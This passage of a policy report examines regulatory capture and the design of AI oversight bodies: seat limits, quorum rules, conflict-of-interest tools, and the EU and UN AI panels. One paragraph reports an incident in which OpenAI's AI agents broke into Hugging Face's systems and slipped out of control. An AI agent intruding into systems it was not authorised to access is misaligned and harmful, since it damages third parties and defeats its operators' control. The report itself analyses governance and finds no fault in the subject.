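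The sample was small and not random, and it included nobody then working for a company that develops such models. Showing interviewees a list of mechanisms may also have prompted some of their answers. The interviews are good evidence of what informed outsiders worried about at the time, weaker evidence of what companies did, and much weaker evidence of the results. No interviewee thought companies were then trying to gain influence through the structure of regulatory bodies, but the interviews took place more than two years before the plan for an industry-run authority.

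*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (June 2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues in a team led from Trinity College Dublin, uses news reports instead. The team drew up a list of 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings, revolving doors and standard-setting by consortia, and looked for them in 100 articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared among themselves, and 75 were Reuters stories from around three global AI summits and the negotiations over the AI Act. The team found 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the 100 articles.

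That total should be treated with caution because it depends heavily on discussion between the two people who read each article. Reading independently, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They then agreed on a list.

The results also depended on the choice of articles, since lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the researchers' own collection but in 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. The list of tactics also includes hyping a technology and complaining of unfair rules, which companies may do without changing any policy. Birhane and colleagues say they measured neither the extent of capture nor its causes, although they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their work is most useful as a catalogue of tactics to look for.

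Neither study compares bodies with and without practitioner members, so neither measures the effect of giving practitioners seats. Both are mostly about outside pressure. If lobbying and control of information are as common as the interviewees believed, removing practitioners from a body would leave much of the industry's influence in place.

### Ball's case for private governance

Dean Ball, who joined the White House science office in 2025, argues that a single public regulator would also be open to capture, and by more than one industry. He doesn't claim that companies can be trusted. Even without corruption, officials who face a hard technical question tend to defer to the firms that understand it. AI also threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers, bankers and media companies, all of whom know how to lobby, and one powerful regulator would give them a single place to press for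 restrictions. Ball's example is a rule requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. On this view, the occupations that captured their own boards could also capture the AI regulator.

He also objects that governments adopt new technology slowly, that Congress has underfunded even the popular agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, and that companies may hesitate to share sensitive information with an official who could use it against them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* treats the regulator itself as a possible threat, noting how quickly Washington revoked one AI policy and replaced it with another. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

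Ball's alternative works as follows:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies that have technical credibility and have shown that they are independent of industry.
2. A developer may choose one of them, which sets safety and security standards and audits the developer every year.
3. A certified developer gets protection from tort suits (private claims for damages) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The protection lapses if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
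4. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations. Every company it certified then loses protection.

Finally, Ball addresses the worry that companies would all choose the most lenient certifier. He argues that if one careless client causes a disaster, the certifier's other clients suffer too, so companies should avoid a certifier known to be lax. He also accepts that the private certifiers would need people from the industry. He suggests making those people sell their shares, barring recent industry employees from the boards and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience.

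The idea comes from work by Gillian Hadfield, the law professor on Canada's AI council, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) aims to solve two problems together. Legislators struggle to turn laws into technical requirements, but if industry writes the requirements, private companies make value choices that belong to the public. California's Senate Bill 813 proposed something similar. According to Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, the attorney general would designate financially independent private organisations, and developers who made a documented effort to meet those organisations' standards would get limited protection from liability.

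### The reply to Ball

The best reply is that public regulators can be captured, but Ball's private bodies may be no harder to capture. Companies would pick their own certifier, partly on cost, and there are so few frontier developers that losing one client could ruin a certifier. The threat to revoke a certifier's licence would also be least credible when it matters most. If one body certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, including the careful ones, so a commission might well decide against it. Ball himself calls the power a blunt instrument, meant for serious misconduct.

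His objections to a public regulator also apply to his commission. Congress could underfund it, and the same lobbies could pressure its members. He would limit the damage by giving it few powers, which makes sense, but a weak commission is also less able to catch a lax certifier. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, worries that the capacity for oversight could decline under such a system. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, argues from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

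The protection from lawsuits is the hardest part to defend, because it takes a remedy from people who had no part in choosing the certifier. Someone whose savings vanish in an AI-assisted fraud could no longer sue the developer for ordinary carelessness. Ball answers that nobody can sue the phone company when a criminal uses a telephone, and that only about half the money from tort cases reaches victims. He would also consider ending the protection above some level of harm, such as $500 million in damage. That would help, because weak rules are most dangerous where the harms are largest.

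Ball makes a good case for using the industry's knowledge, but his case for letting the industry govern itself is weak. He wants several competing bodies, a public licence, independence from industry and limits on who may serve. The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reported to be planning has none of these so far, so his argument does little to support it.

### Which lessons transfer

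These carry over to AI bodies with little change:

- Members can favour their industry sincerely, as Tennessee's medical board did, and AI researchers belong to a smaller and closer professional world.
- Discretionary decisions deserve the most scrutiny, especially when the same members judge both their colleagues and their competitors.
- Waiting for complaints misses the worst conduct. This applies even more strongly to AI, because the victims may not know that a model was involved.

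These carry over weakly:

- Practitioners use rules to keep newcomers out. The cost of computing already does much of that at the frontier, so the danger is greater for open-model developers and smaller firms, and mainly where a body can grant or refuse something they need.
- Bad rules last for decades. AI rules may go out of date much sooner, though agencies can be slow to replace them.
- Members of a trade act as a bloc. AI companies often don't, unless the body admits only those that already agree.

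These do not carry over:

- The estimates of what licensing costs. They depend on differences between states in which occupations need a licence, and nothing in frontier AI resembles that comparison.
- The assumption that a captured body will make rules too strict. AI developers may gain as much from lenient ones.
- Reliance on antitrust law as the main check, since it does little about a lenient standard that leaves competitors free to compete.

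## Does changing who holds the seats change what a body decides?

Practitioners hold the majority on nearly every American licensing board, so researchers have had few boards without a practitioner majority to study. Most studies have tested only whether a board behaves differently with a few more public members. The results weakly suggest that it does, but they rarely separate the effect of the members from the effect of being in a state that chose to add them.

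### More public members on American boards

The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Occupational Regulation* notes that extra public members seem to make licensing boards more responsive to the public's interests, citing a 1990 article by Elizabeth Graddy and Micheal Nichol on the structural reform of these boards. Similarly, between 1986 and 1993, states with public members on their medical boards tended to have entry requirements with an educational justification. Requirements that were harder to justify were associated with more independent boards and with campaign contributions from medical associations.

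These are correlations across states. A legislature that requires public members may also watch its boards more closely, and that closer oversight could lead to better rules no matter who holds the seats.

The evidence on discipline is thinner. Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen (2010) could not show a strong link between the share of public members on medical boards and how often those boards disciplined doctors. Allensworth and Gallagher (2024), in *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, give two reasons why membership may still matter. Physicians dominated the boards in the study, so it could compare small public minorities only with slightly larger ones. Public members may also take their minority status as a sign that they should defer.

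The Arizona Auditor General (1995) had come to a similar view. Some states had slightly raised the share of public members, merged boards or set up an oversight agency, but the auditors thought none of these changes had affected how boards weigh evidence and decide whether to discipline someone. They wanted public members to hold half the seats on health boards and to get better training. Rhode Island had already given the public half the seats on its medical board in 1987. *Privatizing Professional Licensing Boards* (1999), which examined legal and medical boards in Georgia, California and Massachusetts, was more sceptical, calling citizen members a cosmetic change that might improve a board's reputation without ensuring that it served the public.

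*Public Members*, an article in the Journal of Medical Regulation, describes a gastroenterologist who was taking half of the painkillers meant for patients having endoscopies. The physicians on the board at first thought this wrong but not terrible, since the patients had still received some medication. The public members were much more shocked, because they could imagine being the patient. Leming, who sat on the board, recalls that the non-doctors often "pulled the board back to this planet called Earth". One case can't show how often this happens, but it is a direct example of outsiders correcting the shared outlook that made Tennessee's board so forgiving.

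### The cosmetology index

Slivinski (2020), in *A Cosmetology Board Capture Index*, scored the state boards that license hairdressers and beauticians. He calculated the share of each board's seats that the law gives to licence holders, cosmetology schools and the public, converted the shares into scores, and counted the public score twice. New York's board ranked as the most captured, with seven licence holders, two school representatives and no public members. Maine, which abolished its board in 2009 and has a state department issue licences, scored zero.

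The training required for a cosmetology licence takes an average of 435 days in the eight most captured states, 50 days more than the national average of 385.

Slivinski warns that the causation could run the other way, because states inclined towards high barriers may also create boards that help keep those barriers. Legislatures also usually set the training hours, and the two boards that Slivinski names as setting some or all of the requirements, in Minnesota and West Virginia, are not among the eight. The boards' own votes therefore probably explain little of the gap. Practitioners might still have caused the gap by persuading legislators, who often defer to a board as the expert on its trade, but they could also do that through their association.

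The group of eight may also include a misplaced state. Slivinski's list of seats gives Oklahoma one public member out of eleven, but he counts it as having none in his index. In a group this small, one misplaced state could shift the average noticeably.

The Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Arizona, cites a larger gap of more than 90 days. It compares the states where insiders have complete control with those where they have the least, which require about 340 days. Comparing two extremes gives a bigger number than comparing one extreme with the average, but it doesn't make the causal claim any stronger.

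A change in Arizona allows a better test. In 2020 the state moved two of the seven seats on its cosmetology board from insiders to the public, giving public members a four-to-three majority. Researchers could compare the board's fees, complaints and enforcement before and after the change with those of boards in similar states that made no such change. This would cover only one board in one state, but the membership changed by law on a known date.

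### Britain's half-lay medical council

For 150 years, the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, was itself a body of doctors. It lost public confidence after a series of scandals, the worst involving Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered hundreds of patients. The official inquiry concluded that wherever the GMC's process left room for discretion, fairness to the doctor came ahead of protecting patients.

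Lay members now hold half the seats on the GMC's council. Doctors used to elect the council's members, but the Privy Council, a formal body of government advisers, now appoints them through open competition. Serious disciplinary cases, which the GMC used to decide, now go to a separate tribunal service. It hears them in panels of three, usually a legally qualified chair, one lay member and one doctor. In the six months before the first Covid lockdown, doctors were in the minority on the panels for 108 of the 152 new cases.

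To see whether this system is stricter, Allensworth and Gallagher compared five years of decisions by Tennessee's medical board with two years of British tribunal decisions, 482 cases in all. They counted a penalty as severe if it stopped the doctor from practising, even temporarily.

| | Tennessee | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Severe penalties, all cases | 56% | 88% |
| Severe penalties, sexual misconduct | 67% | 95% |
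| Severe penalties, fraud | 63% | 89% |
| Doctors receiving a severe penalty in 2018 | 1 in 535 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Complaints in 2018 | 1 for every 7 doctors | 1 for every 30 doctors |

The last two rows give mixed evidence. Tennessee imposed severe penalties on a larger share of its doctors than Britain did. Allensworth and Gallagher reply that there is probably more misconduct to punish in Tennessee, where doctors can profit from selling prescriptions and have helped to fuel an opioid crisis. Relative to complaints, Britain was stricter, since 2.3 per cent of complaints there led to severe penalties, compared with 1.3 per cent in Tennessee. But patients in the two countries may complain for different reasons, so this doesn't settle which was stricter.

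The cases were also selected differently. In Britain, GMC staff can close a minor case or settle it with a warning before it reaches a tribunal. In 2023, only 210 of the 842 cases that got past the first check ended in public. The Tennessee figures include settlements, some of them presumably over milder conduct. A tribunal that sees only the worst cases will impose severe penalties more often even if its members are no stricter.

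Even if the British system is tougher, who holds the seats may not be the reason. Tribunal members are paid and trained, and must follow detailed public guidance on penalties. A national watchdog reviews their decisions and can appeal against lenient ones. These reforms were part of the same overhaul, and Allensworth and Gallagher don't compare the GMC's decisions before and after it.

A cleaner comparison is possible in Britain, where some panels have two doctors and others have one, under the same guidance and appeal rules. Comparing their penalties for similar misconduct would nearly isolate the effect of membership, as long as the service didn't send particular kinds of case to particular panels. Allensworth and Gallagher describe the case of Katy McAllister, a doctor who had supplied drugs to a friend who then died. She came before six panels, three of each kind. One doctor's case can't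 show a pattern, but the service publishes its decisions, so a larger comparison may be possible.

The Legal Services Act 2007 created a Legal Services Board with a lay majority to oversee the bodies that regulate solicitors, barristers and other lawyers in England and Wales. The Act's definition of "lay" is unusually strict and excludes anyone who has ever been authorised to practise law. The board doesn't discipline lawyers itself, so any effect on discipline would be indirect, and no one seems to have measured it.

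### How public seats fail

The simplest failure is an empty seat, which Allensworth often found in boards' minutes. Wisconsin law reserves two of the dentistry board's eleven seats for the public, but the Badger Institute, a conservative think tank in the state, found only one of the two filled. The institute's *Wisconsin licensing boards are routinely in violation of law requiring public representation* argues that the state should either obey these laws or abolish them. Practitioners can carry on without the missing member, so neither they nor a busy governor has much reason to fill the seat quickly. Slivinski suggests giving people a right to challenge decisions that a board makes while a public seat is vacant, which would at least give boards and governors more reason to fill it.

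Public members who do attend may know too little to speak up. The Platte Institute's *Arizona law avoids regulatory capture of job licensing laws* asks how many questions a layperson is likely to raise in a room full of practitioners, especially in medicine. The professions use this concern to argue against public majorities. ARPL, an alliance of professional associations, warns that boards would overlook details that matter for safety if public members replaced experts.

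Allensworth and Gallagher argue that a disciplinary panel needs only one practitioner, because either side can call expert witnesses and most cases involve conduct that anyone can judge, such as trading prescriptions for sex. They add that doctors on a board lack expertise in law and regulation. The argument works well for discipline, but less well for deciding whether a test of an AI model measures what it is meant to measure. A public member of an AI body often needs technical knowledge, which some computer scientists have without any stake in the industry.

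Some public members have a financial stake in the field they regulate. Many states don't bar cosmetology school owners from public seats, although they profit from every extra hour of required training. Slivinski wants a rule that excludes anyone who has a direct financial interest or has ever held a licence in the field.

Trade associations often choose who fills the practitioners' seats. *Choosing the Gatekeepers* (Slivinski, 2022), a study for the Pacific Legal Foundation, examined the laws for 17 occupations that every state licenses. It found 96 cases, in 23 states, in which the governor must appoint practitioners from an association's list or accept the winners of an election among licence holders. Louisiana has such rules for twelve of the occupations and Alabama for eleven. The rules cover podiatrists in ten states, and dentists, nurses and optometrists in eight each.

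Those 96 cases are about 11 per cent of the 850 possible combinations of state and occupation, so governors are usually free to choose. Slivinski left out laws that only tell the governor to consult an association, and he did not test whether captured nominations lead to different decisions. The concern is still reasonable, because two dentists with the same income may have very different views about kiosks, and an association that controls the list can ensure that only one of them is eligible. Slivinski's model law would let associations recommend people but leave the governor free to ignore the recommendations.

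### A quorum that hands over control

Vacancies and voting rules can undo a majority held by public members, even when everyone follows the rules. Suppose an AI council has nine seats, four for industry and five for the public. A meeting needs a quorum of five members, and a majority of those present decides.

Two public seats are vacant and one public member is ill. Six people attend, more than a quorum, and four of them are from industry. Those four can pass anything they agree on by four votes to two, even though the council's founding law gives public members a majority.

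The council might try to prevent this by requiring six of the nine possible votes to adopt a rule. The four industry members could no longer pass a rule on their own, but they could block any rule, even at a full meeting, because the five public members would be one vote short. On a licensing board, that veto could count as control under the Supreme Court's "controlling number" test.

| Rule | With two public and four industry members present, can industry pass a rule alone? | Can it block one at that meeting? | Can it block one when all nine members are available? |
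|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of those present, quorum of five | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, but one public member must attend | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, but with a quorum of seven | No meeting | Yes | Yes, if three stay away |
| Six votes out of nine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Five votes out of nine | No | Yes | No |
| Quorum of three public members; industry votes capped at one fewer than public votes | No meeting | Only until a third public member attends | No |

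Slivinski's proposal to require a public member for a quorum is aimed at boards that meet without one, so it wouldn't help here, where two are present. A higher quorum would prevent this meeting, but it would also let industry members block later ones by staying away. With two seats vacant, a quorum of seven would let a single absent member block a meeting.

Requiring five votes out of nine is the best simple fix. Industry would always need at least one public vote, and the public members could act without industry if all their seats were filled. But vacancies would still be a problem, because if only three public seats were filled, those members would need two industry votes to pass anything.

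The cap in the last row also covers vacancies. If three public members and four industry members attend, only two of the industry members may vote, so the public members win any vote on which they agree. The drawback is that three people could make rules for a whole industry. Naming a substitute for each public seat and setting a deadline for filling vacancies would make that rare.

A council could also set its voting thresholds according to the harm it wants to prevent. It might require only five votes for a safety duty that applies to every developer, where the main risk is that industry blocks the duty, and six to deny one company a certificate, where the main risk is that the company's rivals vote together against it.

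### Seat limits at three American regulators

Congress and regulators have already had to choose such limits for other private bodies with public powers.

| Body | Seats | Balance | Who fills them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA, brokers | 16 to 25 | Public governors must outnumber industry governors | Member firms elect seven industry governors; the board appoints most of the rest |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), auditors | 5, full-time | Exactly two must be, or have been, certified accountants | Securities and Exchange Commission |
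| Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA), racing | 9 | Five independent members and four from industry | An independent nominating committee chose the first board |

FINRA's by-laws have the most useful definition of who counts as industry. It covers anyone who has worked for a broker in the past year, owns more than 5 per cent of one, or has more than 10 per cent of their wealth invested in brokers. It also covers professionals who get at least 20 per cent of their fees from brokers, so a lawyer who has never sold a share can be an industry governor.

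The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, is stricter about the PCAOB. Members may not do other professional work or take money from accounting firms, except fixed payments such as a pension. An accountant who chairs the board must have been out of practice for at least five years. These rules let the board keep auditors' knowledge without having members who still earn their living from audits.

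The 2020 law behind HISA uses the same five-to-four split as the council in the example. It allows at most one industry member from each group, such as trainers, racetracks or veterinarians. It also bars anyone with a financial interest in the racehorses it covers from every seat, including the industry ones, so a former trainer could serve but an active one could not.

These limits show what Congress, the SEC and the industries were willing to accept. They are weak evidence that one split works better than another, because nobody has run any of these bodies with a different board for comparison.

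### Membership rules for AI bodies

Public members should hold a majority of all seats on any body that can bind companies or withhold something they need, and the voting rules should preserve that majority when seats are empty. This recommendation is based more on how boards have used their discretion than on any measured effect of adding public members. The American studies suggest that one or two public seats will change little. An advisory council can reasonably have more industry members, but it should still disclose which group each member belongs to.

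The harder job is deciding who counts as public, as with the professor on Canada's AI council who also works for Google.

Investors should count as industry. FINRA's test of wealth is a better model for AI than its test of ownership, because someone with 0.01 per cent of a company worth $500 billion has $50 million at stake but falls far below a 5 per cent ownership threshold. The test should cover venture capitalists and former employees who kept their shares.

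*Former staff* are harder to classify, because they are among the few outsiders who know how companies build and test frontier models. A lifetime exclusion like the Legal Services Board's would waste much of that knowledge. A single year, as at FINRA, seems short for a field in which people move easily between companies and government. A reasonable compromise would be to count them as industry for perhaps three years, and for as long as they hold shares, although there's no evidence that three years is better than two or five. They could still serve in an industry seat during that time.

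Grant holders should count as industry only when company money exceeds a set share of their laboratory's budget, since a ban on any company money would exclude many university laboratories. FINRA's 20 per cent threshold could be a starting point. A laboratory that spends $2 million a year and gets $500,000 of that from a developer, in cash or free computing, would be over the threshold at 25 per cent, so its director would count as industry. Money from a foundation whose wealth is in a developer's shares should also count towards the industry total, but government grants should not.

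Industry seats also need a per-company limit, as at HISA. An AI body could reserve one seat each for a leading developer, a developer of open models, a smaller firm and a business that buys AI. Two companies should count as one if either holds a large stake in the other. Google, for example, is a major investor in Anthropic, so two of SAFA's three founders are not fully independent of each other.

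Companies and their associations may know the best candidates for the industry seats and should be free to suggest them, but someone else should choose. Companies should have no say over the public seats. Public members should get pay and training, as British tribunal members already do, and technical staff of their own. A public majority that depends on the industry members to explain every test may vote the way those members would have voted.

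## Which conflict-of-interest rules change decisions?

A seat limit caps industry's votes, but someone in a public seat may still own shares in a developer, run a laboratory funded by its grants or hope to work for it. Governments have six main tools for managing these interests, and most bodies combine several.

| Tool | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on eligibility | People with a listed tie cannot serve | Ties missing from the list, or ties that ended just before appointment |
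| Disclosure | Members declare their interests to officials or the public | The member still takes part, and others must guess how far to discount their advice |
| Recusal | A member stays out of a decision because of a personal interest in it | Influence over the agenda and over colleagues |
| Waiver | An official lets a conflicted member take part because the interest is small or the expertise is scarce | The conflict itself, and the official's own wish to have the expert |
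| Sale of holdings | Members sell their shares before serving | Friendships, loyalty and hopes of a later job |
| Waiting period | People must wait before moving between the industry and the body | Whatever they expect to happen when the period ends |

### How American "representatives" escape the ethics rules

DHS made every member of its AI board a representative, which exempted them from the rules that bind *special government employees*, temporary officials who normally work no more than 130 days a year. Federal criminal law forbids these employees to take part in a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse, minor child, employer or company with which they are negotiating for a job. They report their finances to ethics officials, who can require recusal or a sale of shares, or arrange a waiver. Representatives usually don't have to report their finances.

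Exempting representatives from conflict-of-interest review makes sense when a union official argues for the union, because everyone knows whose interests the official represents. It doesn't make sense when an agency appoints someone as a representative but wants them for their expertise. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that some agencies had appointed experts as representatives of their field, which exempted them from review. The DHS board had the same problem, since it is hard to say what interest a Stanford professor represented.

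Making the executives special government employees would have changed less than one might expect, partly because advice on broad national policy often isn't a "particular matter." Ethics rules also let advisory committee members work on a regulation that affects their employer, as long as it affects the whole class of employers in the same way. That exemption covers a member's job but not their shares, so a chief executive with a large holding would probably still need a waiver.

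Conflict-of-interest waivers can be broad. In 2025 the White House issued two to David Sacks, a venture investor who was then its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. They let him work on both subjects on the ground that his remaining investments were not substantial enough to affect his judgement. The White House published the waivers, so critics could at least see and dispute that reasoning.

### Votes on new drugs

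The best evidence on whether financial ties change decisions comes from the expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Their members vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

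Committee members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. Members who sat on advisory boards for that company alone had almost five times the odds of members with no ties. If a member with no ties would have voted for the drug half the time, these figures imply about 60 per cent for members with ties only to the company and 83 per cent for those on its advisory boards alone. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds of members with no ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

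The ties may not have caused the votes, because a company may invite doctors who already like its drug onto its board. The FDA also kept out some people with large conflicts, so their votes are missing from the data.

Conflicts of interest may affect votes without changing the result. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 FDA drug meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings, but only 1 per cent of members stood aside. When they recalculated the votes without the conflicted members, the margins were usually less favourable to the drug, but the majority did not change at any meeting. Conflicted votes would be more likely to change the result in a closely divided committee.

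Pham-Kanter's finding about competitors may apply to only some AI oversight decisions. A doctor who consults for five drug companies gains little from approving one company's drug. Similarly, a researcher with grants from several developers may be a fair judge of whether one developer's model passed a test. But if the question is whether to require outside audits at all, ties to five developers could all bias the researcher in the same direction.

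### When disclosure makes advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies rely on disclosure. Disclosure is cheap and excludes nobody, but it can make advice more biased.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. One student, the estimator, saw a jar briefly from a distance and guessed its value. Another student, the adviser, could examine the jar more closely and suggest a figure. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more if the estimator was accurate, while others earned more the higher the estimator guessed.

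Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who gained when the estimator guessed high suggested about $20 if the estimator didn't know about the conflict of interest, and about $24 if the estimator did. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than estimators who didn't know.

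Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted, or may feel entitled to push harder once the other person has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested both explanations in further experiments. They also found that showing people unbiased advice alongside the biased advice was a partial remedy.

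Later experiments have had mixed results. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure worked better when people could pay to punish a biased adviser. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein (2014) let advisers decide whether to accept a conflict. Those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to refuse, and so gave less biased advice.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain co-authored the 2005 experiment, so he has some stake in defending it. But the objection fits the doctors on Tennessee's medical board, who seem to have sincerely sympathised with the colleagues they let off.

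Unlike players in the coin game, members of an oversight body meet repeatedly and can question one another. I think disclosure does the most good before appointment, when officials can still reject a candidate and the candidate can still turn down the money. After appointment, comparing a conflicted member's advice with an assessment from someone without a stake works better than leaving colleagues to guess how much to discount the advice. In *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, Moore concludes that policymakers should look more at eliminating conflicts.

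### The rules for the EU and UN panels

The EU's scientific panel bars some ties to AI providers and also uses disclosure and recusal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) prohibits members from working for an AI provider during their two-year term, or having a contract with one, if that could affect their independence. Past employment does not disqualify them. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, is among the 60 experts on the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

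An earlier draft was stricter. It would have barred experts from having any financial or other interest in a provider, according to ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*, which comes from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. In the final version, members only have to declare such interests. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) requires applicants to list:

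- jobs, consultancies and unpaid posts in the field over the past five years;
- research support over the same period, to them or their institution, including support other than money;
- any investment of more than €10,000 in one company with an interest in the field, or one that carries 5 per cent of its votes;
- relevant patents, past testimony, and the interests of spouses, children and parents.

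Commission officials decide whether a declared interest is a conflict. They can reject the applicant, or appoint them but exclude them from particular meetings, drafting work or votes. They consider conflicts again when they assign each task, and they publish the declarations. The regulation sets no waiting period for members who later join a provider.

These rules don't cover everyone who advises the Commission on AI. In June 2026, campaign groups objected when the Commission chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens' supervisory board, to advise it on industrial uses of AI (Haeck 2026, *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*). One of those groups said Snabe had suspended advisory roles at Google Cloud and C3.ai but still chaired the Siemens board (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov 2026, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission*). The European Ombudsman opened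 an inquiry into the appointment in September (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*), but that is not a finding against Snabe or the Commission.

Contractors can raise the same problem. In 2025, two campaign groups alleged conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support work on the Code of Practice (Euronews, 2025).

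The UN's panel relies more on disclosure. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts when nominated, and members to keep disclosing them while they serve. Voluntary contributions must be made public. But the resolution doesn't bar company employees from serving, require the UN to publish members' declarations, or specify when a member must stand aside.

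The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* attributes the gaps to governments' failure to agree on fuller principles. By contrast, the international panels on climate change and biodiversity each have a plenary of member states that decides conflict-of-interest policy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed choosing experts with no direct ties to industry or government.

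The United Nations' *FAQ* presents disclosure and service in a personal capacity as the safeguards of the panel's independence. The UN seems to do somewhat more in practice. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. But outsiders can't tell who must recuse themselves or from which matters.

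### The dispute over the UN panel

In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden noted in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's first report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions. The report also included no declarations by individual members. The researchers wanted itemised declarations and a standing committee with recusal rules, but said the gaps were not evidence of capture. They disclosed that Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and that the site that published their article had received Omidyar money.

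The accusation became more serious on 25 September, when Byline Times, a British news outlet, published an investigation. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose work the panel assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. That would confirm that some members had interests to manage, which is to be expected on a panel of 40 AI specialists, but not that those interests changed anything the panel wrote. No official inquiry appears to have made a finding on that.

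The panel's first thematic brief, dated 21 September, gives some idea of what bias might look like. It examined an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated the incident mainly as a failure to align the model and gave too little weight to OpenAI's liability. They also criticise the panel's opacity.

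Playing down liability would suit OpenAI, but a UN document about its agents slipping out of control is not good publicity, and many AI safety researchers would frame the incident the same way without any donor. In their July article, Tucker and colleagues had already said that the panel's priorities resembled the research agendas of its most prominent members, whose integrity they did not doubt. Readers could judge these explanations better if the panel published its declarations of interest and the arguments that members made but lost.

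Ties to governments matter too. When the UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

### One expert with several posts

Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU panel and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. He also chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned. His posts are public, and governments have good reason to want his advice. In November 2026 Kahl asked who checks how the posts affect one another, and said such questions were for the institutions, "not allegations against the scientist".

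Kahl's clearest example is the Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Bengio joined its expert advisory board in July 2025. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million and was supporting 60 projects, one of which Bengio leads at LawZero. In answer to a question in the House of Lords, the government said that LawZero's grant was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months and that the advisory board has no role in choosing grants. It did not answer the part of the question about members' declared interests and recusal arrangements.

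Keeping the board out of grant decisions deals with the most obvious conflict, but members may still have influenced the priorities that applicants had to meet. The fund published its first call for proposals on the day it announced the board, so members could have shaped that call only if officials had consulted them beforehand. The government could easily disclose whether they did.

A contract with Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, raised a similar question. In April 2025 the government gave notice that it would pay Mila £720,000 to support work on the safety report, without inviting other bids. Officials had assessed conflicts of interest, as the law requires. When a member of the Lords asked for the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that it existed. Kahl reports no finding that Bengio broke a rule or gained personally, and the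 grant went to LawZero rather than to him.

Holding several posts carries another risk, unrelated to money. If the British, EU and UN bodies all reach the same conclusion, a minister may treat it as three independent opinions even though one scientist contributed to all three. Each body could list its members' other posts in its reports and, when it reviews work that a member has chaired, ask someone else to lead the review.

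### Ties that matter more in AI

Shares are a bigger problem in AI than in dentistry because early employees of a successful developer can own millions of dollars' worth. Some developers are not listed on a stock exchange, so former staff may have few chances to sell. Full-time US officials who must sell assets to avoid a conflict can postpone the capital gains tax, but special government employees cannot, so an unpaid adviser who sells shares to serve for a few days could face a large tax bill.

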